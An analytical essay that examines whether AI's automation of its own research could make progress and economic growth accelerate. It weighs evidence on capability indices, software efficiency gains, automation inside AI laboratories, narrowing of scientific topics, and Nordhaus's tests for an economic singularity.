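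At a ratio of exactly one, growth stays at its new, higher rate. Ord gives a more plausible reason for growth to settle at a higher rate. Every round of improvement takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. He calls this the generation time. If each generation is twice as good as the last and takes a year, growth is exponential, with efficiency doubling every year. If AI shortens the generation time to a month, efficiency rises 4,096-fold a year. If the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, at that faster rate.

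For growth to reach infinity at a finite date, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time. Solomonoff's model meets this condition because each generation takes half as long as the one before. If generations cannot get shorter than some minimum length, such a singularity is impossible, however large each improvement is. Growth can still accelerate for as long as each generation improves by a larger percentage than the last, so a rising growth rate does not prove that growth is hyperbolic. For example, if monthly growth in output rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in equal steps, output would still be finite at every date.

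Ord thinks a likely sequence is steady growth at a human pace, then acceleration as AI shortens each generation, then much faster steady growth, and finally a plateau. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect limits to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, but say nobody knows when those limits would take effect. The plateau could be far above today's level.

Acceleration in AI software might also do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve software from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere. A program can test a faster algorithm in seconds, but a new drug has to go through clinical trials. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time while national productivity grows at close to its old rate.

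## What the evidence from AI shows so far

Bloom and colleagues found that progress in chips and crops stayed steady only because research effort kept growing. AI research can be checked for the same pattern. AI systems have improved quickly, but laboratories have also expanded their computing, spending and staff very quickly. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, progress should now be faster than those inputs alone would produce.

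### Capabilities and inputs

Epoch AI combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test can track progress for long, because early systems fail every question on a hard test and later ones answer every question on an easy test correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links tests through the systems that took more than one of them. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024.

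Inputs to AI have grown much faster than research effort in chips ever did. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than twenty times its spending in all of 2023. The two spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Publications* page, and most of the figures below come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading models | 4- to 5-fold |
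| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Staff at leading laboratories, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold |

We can't simply divide growth in the index by growth in these inputs to get research productivity, because research productivity is based on percentage growth and percentage changes in the index have no clear meaning. A rise from 150 to 165 points is 10%, but if Epoch AI had set its zero 100 points higher, the same rise would run from 50 to 65, or 30%. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the same 15-point rise a three-million-fold gain.

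The task length that METR measures at least has a familiar unit, and its growth has accelerated. Tadepalli reports that it doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, compared with every 131 days since 2023, equivalent to about 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. However, laboratories began hiring much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so more research may explain the acceleration. It is also unclear whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as much progress as going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

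The index is more useful if we consider how much computing it takes to gain each point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the computing behind a model adds about 4.5 points, so a tenfold increase adds 15. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better software cuts the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these changes increase effective computing about elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. That would add 15 points a year, almost exactly the index's actual rise.

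This looks a lot like the older pattern. The index rises in a straight line because effective computing grows exponentially. If laboratories stopped adding hardware and software efficiency kept tripling each year, the index would rise by only about 7 points a year. Even that pace might require ever more research.

### How fast the software improves

Software efficiency is a better basis for measuring research productivity because it has a natural unit, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, but estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

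The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds model size and the amount of training data fixed, and so leaves out any gain from choosing a better size or using more data. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks how little computing later models need to match earlier ones. It averages the results for different capability levels using subjective weights. Catching up is also probably easier than advancing the frontier, because developers who are behind can copy the leader's methods or train on its models' output.

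Most estimates lie well between these extremes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from February 2026, finds severalfold yearly gains in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a fivefold gain for Meta's LLaMA models, with a range of twofold to tenfold. A second method in the paper gives an eightfold gain.

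The table shows the values of λ/β that some of these estimates would imply. This ratio has to be above one for fully automated research to accelerate on fixed hardware. The last column follows Cunningham and colleagues in assuming that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model size and data | 1.6-fold | 0.4 |
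| Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| LLaMA models | 5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| Catching up with earlier models | 60-fold | 3.7 |

Whether progress accelerates depends largely on which estimate of efficiency gains is used. Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 comes from pooling four estimates of efficiency. Progress never accelerated in the one-fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it accelerated 85% of the time in the one-fifth with the fastest. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all his other inputs combined.

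Laboratories also need both to train models efficiently and to run them efficiently, and most estimates measure training efficiency, which is less relevant here. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much computing a finished model uses. Tadepalli gives most weight to an estimate that running efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. But that estimate uses the prices of a few openly available models on one test of science questions between April 2024 and November 2025, whereas his figure for staff growth goes back to late 2022.

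A more basic problem is that some measured gains may not come from new research. One reason is that the benefit of some innovations depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps far more in large training runs than in small ones. Their paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the main innovations of 2012–2023 by training small models with and without them. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and a survey of other methods added less than another tenfold, although Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold.

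Suppose a new design doubles efficiency in a small training run and raises it fiftyfold in a large one. A laboratory that adopts the design and keeps buying computers will record efficiency gains for years without inventing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computing, about fourfold a year for notable models, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. If so, measured progress per researcher includes gains that came from more hardware, and λ/β on fixed hardware is lower than the table implies.

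### What automation has done inside laboratories

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far AI had automated it. The company used its own models for the ratings and has not published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the result.

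A 26% share implies less acceleration than it might seem to. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If the automated tasks could partly make up for the others, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research would go at most about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety and capability report from the same month, finds no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, which is compatible with the 26% share.

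Most of the other evidence also comes from the developers. Cunningham and colleagues collect the first five figures below, and the last is from Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI, as Anthropic's staff judged it | About 4-fold | Anthropic |
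| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI coding tools | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from AI, as technical workers judged it | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR |
| Working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code | About 8% in mid-2026, up from 2% a year earlier | Epoch AI |

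Lines of code are a weak measure of research, since AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have written. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and the figures from METR and Epoch AI also show an upward trend, so some speed-up is likely, though its size is much less certain.

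High scores on Epoch AI's index don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch reported that it had given real tasks from its own office to six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Cunningham and colleagues used these reported gains to estimate that each point on the index raises research effort by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires research effort to double with every 4.5 points, which would be about a twelvefold rise over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely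 too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to meet the condition, but that it is getting stronger.

That conclusion depends on setting λ/β at one. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, λ/β is about 2.1, the 16 points had to raise research effort only 3.2-fold, and the reported gain would already be enough. But the feedback may be weaker than their calculation suggests. Engineering is only part of research, so a fourfold gain for engineers raises total research effort by less. The share of OpenAI's computing used by its coding tools has also grown 100-fold, so research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower λ/β.

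Their calculation also leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts and estimates that AI's research taste now doubles with every 4.6 points on the index. That almost meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition, but a laboratory would get the full benefit only if AI directed all its experiments. When *TasteVal* puts this rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the share of simulations in which better taste alone produces a singularity rises from 51% to 88%. Those simulations start after AI has fully automated coding and assume that the recent rate continues, so they provide little evidence about whether acceleration has begun.

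### More papers on fewer topics

Outside AI laboratories, AI has clearly raised the number of papers that scientists write. Castellacci and colleagues review a study by Kusumegi and colleagues of 2.1 million preprints. In that study, researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers. Many of the additional manuscripts used more complex language but had weaker content.

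Hao and colleagues found a similar contrast in 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6%, and their engagement with each other's work fell by 22%, as AI-assisted research moved towards areas with plenty of data.

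The threefold difference probably overstates how much AI helps a given scientist, since productive and well-funded scientists may adopt it first. The narrowing of topics is small by comparison, but it still matters for growth because more papers on the same questions mean more duplication, and so a lower λ.

AI that writes whole papers has so far been weakest at choosing what to study. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers that AI systems produced on their own with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Only seven of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both the quality of the idea and the quality of the work. Ideas accounted for about 71% of the gap between the AI and human papers. Nearly three-quarters of the AI papers used the same statistical method, which compares changes over time in places that did and did not adopt a policy. Li used AI models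 as judges, and those that rated ideas were trained on past publication decisions, so they may favour the kinds of ideas leading journals already publish.

### Do stronger breakthroughs run out sooner?

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that such concentration can use up the variety that the next breakthrough needs. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They counted a noun in a title or abstract as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years, and as a dead idea after three years below that level.

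They divided the record at two breakthroughs, the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017. For each period, they fitted an S-curve to the number of living ideas and allowed for a decline at the end. Each breakthrough raised the curve's ceiling, but the number of ideas then fell below the curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after advances in electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

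Attention also narrowed after 2017. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from zero to one, had been flat since 1990 for keywords in computer science papers, but rose from 0.26 to 0.33. Of 918,862 moves researchers made between the broad areas of AI, systems and theory, 54% were into AI. Peer reviewers' confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

In the debate over S-curves, Kurzweil assumes that a new paradigm will arrive when the old one levels off, but Lu and colleagues offer a reason why a very successful paradigm might delay its successor. Economists usually assume that the difficulty of research depends on how much people have already discovered. In this account, it also depends on how many different things researchers are trying.

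But two breakthroughs in one field don't establish that stronger breakthroughs are exhausted sooner. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim about large language models. The method may also exaggerate the latest decline. An idea counts in a given year only if it appears often enough in the next year too, and a database copied in December 2025 would be missing some of that year's papers. Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas, since engineers could make a model ten times as efficient without adding a new word. AI capabilities kept rising throughout the supposed exhaustion.

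### Nordhaus's tests and the wider economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus asked what national statistics should show if computing were about to make economic growth accelerate without limit, and he looked for two kinds of evidence.

First, rapid progress in one sector can come to dominate the economy only if people spend a growing share of their income on its products. If the price of computing falls by 20% and people buy 15% more, their spending on it drops by 8%, and further progress in computing matters less to the economy. If they buy 40% more, their spending rises by 12%, and further progress matters more.

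The second concerns production. If companies can easily replace workers with computers and software, then as computing gets cheaper, capital should receive a rising share of income, information technology should make up a rising share of capital, and productivity growth should speed up.

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of his tests came out negative. Spending had generally not shifted towards the products whose prices fell fastest, and productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of American income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but too slowly to suggest a singularity soon.

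Recent data on AI look more favourable on the first kind of test. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023, while Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Together, these figures imply that customers buy 15 to 30 times as much AI work every year, far more than enough to offset the fall in price. The true increase is probably smaller, because many customers switch to newer, more expensive models instead of buying the old ones cheaply. AI is also still a small part of total spending, and early growth in a new product is a poor guide to what happens once most people have it.

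Productivity data show no comparable change. American TFP grew about 1.1% a year between 2017 and 2024, well within its historical range, though those figures end before the most capable AI systems appeared. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, an August 2026 report listed by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, argues that official figures understate American growth. Even if that is correct, adjusting one year's figure would not show acceleration, because Nordhaus's test requires the growth rate to keep rising.

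Companies report little effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The economist Daron Acemoglu has forecast an even smaller gain for the whole economy, of 0.66% in TFP over a decade. If the executives are right and the whole gain shows up in American TFP, annual TFP growth would rise by about 0.5 percentage points to about 1.6%, still below the 1.9% that Gordon estimates for 1920–1970.
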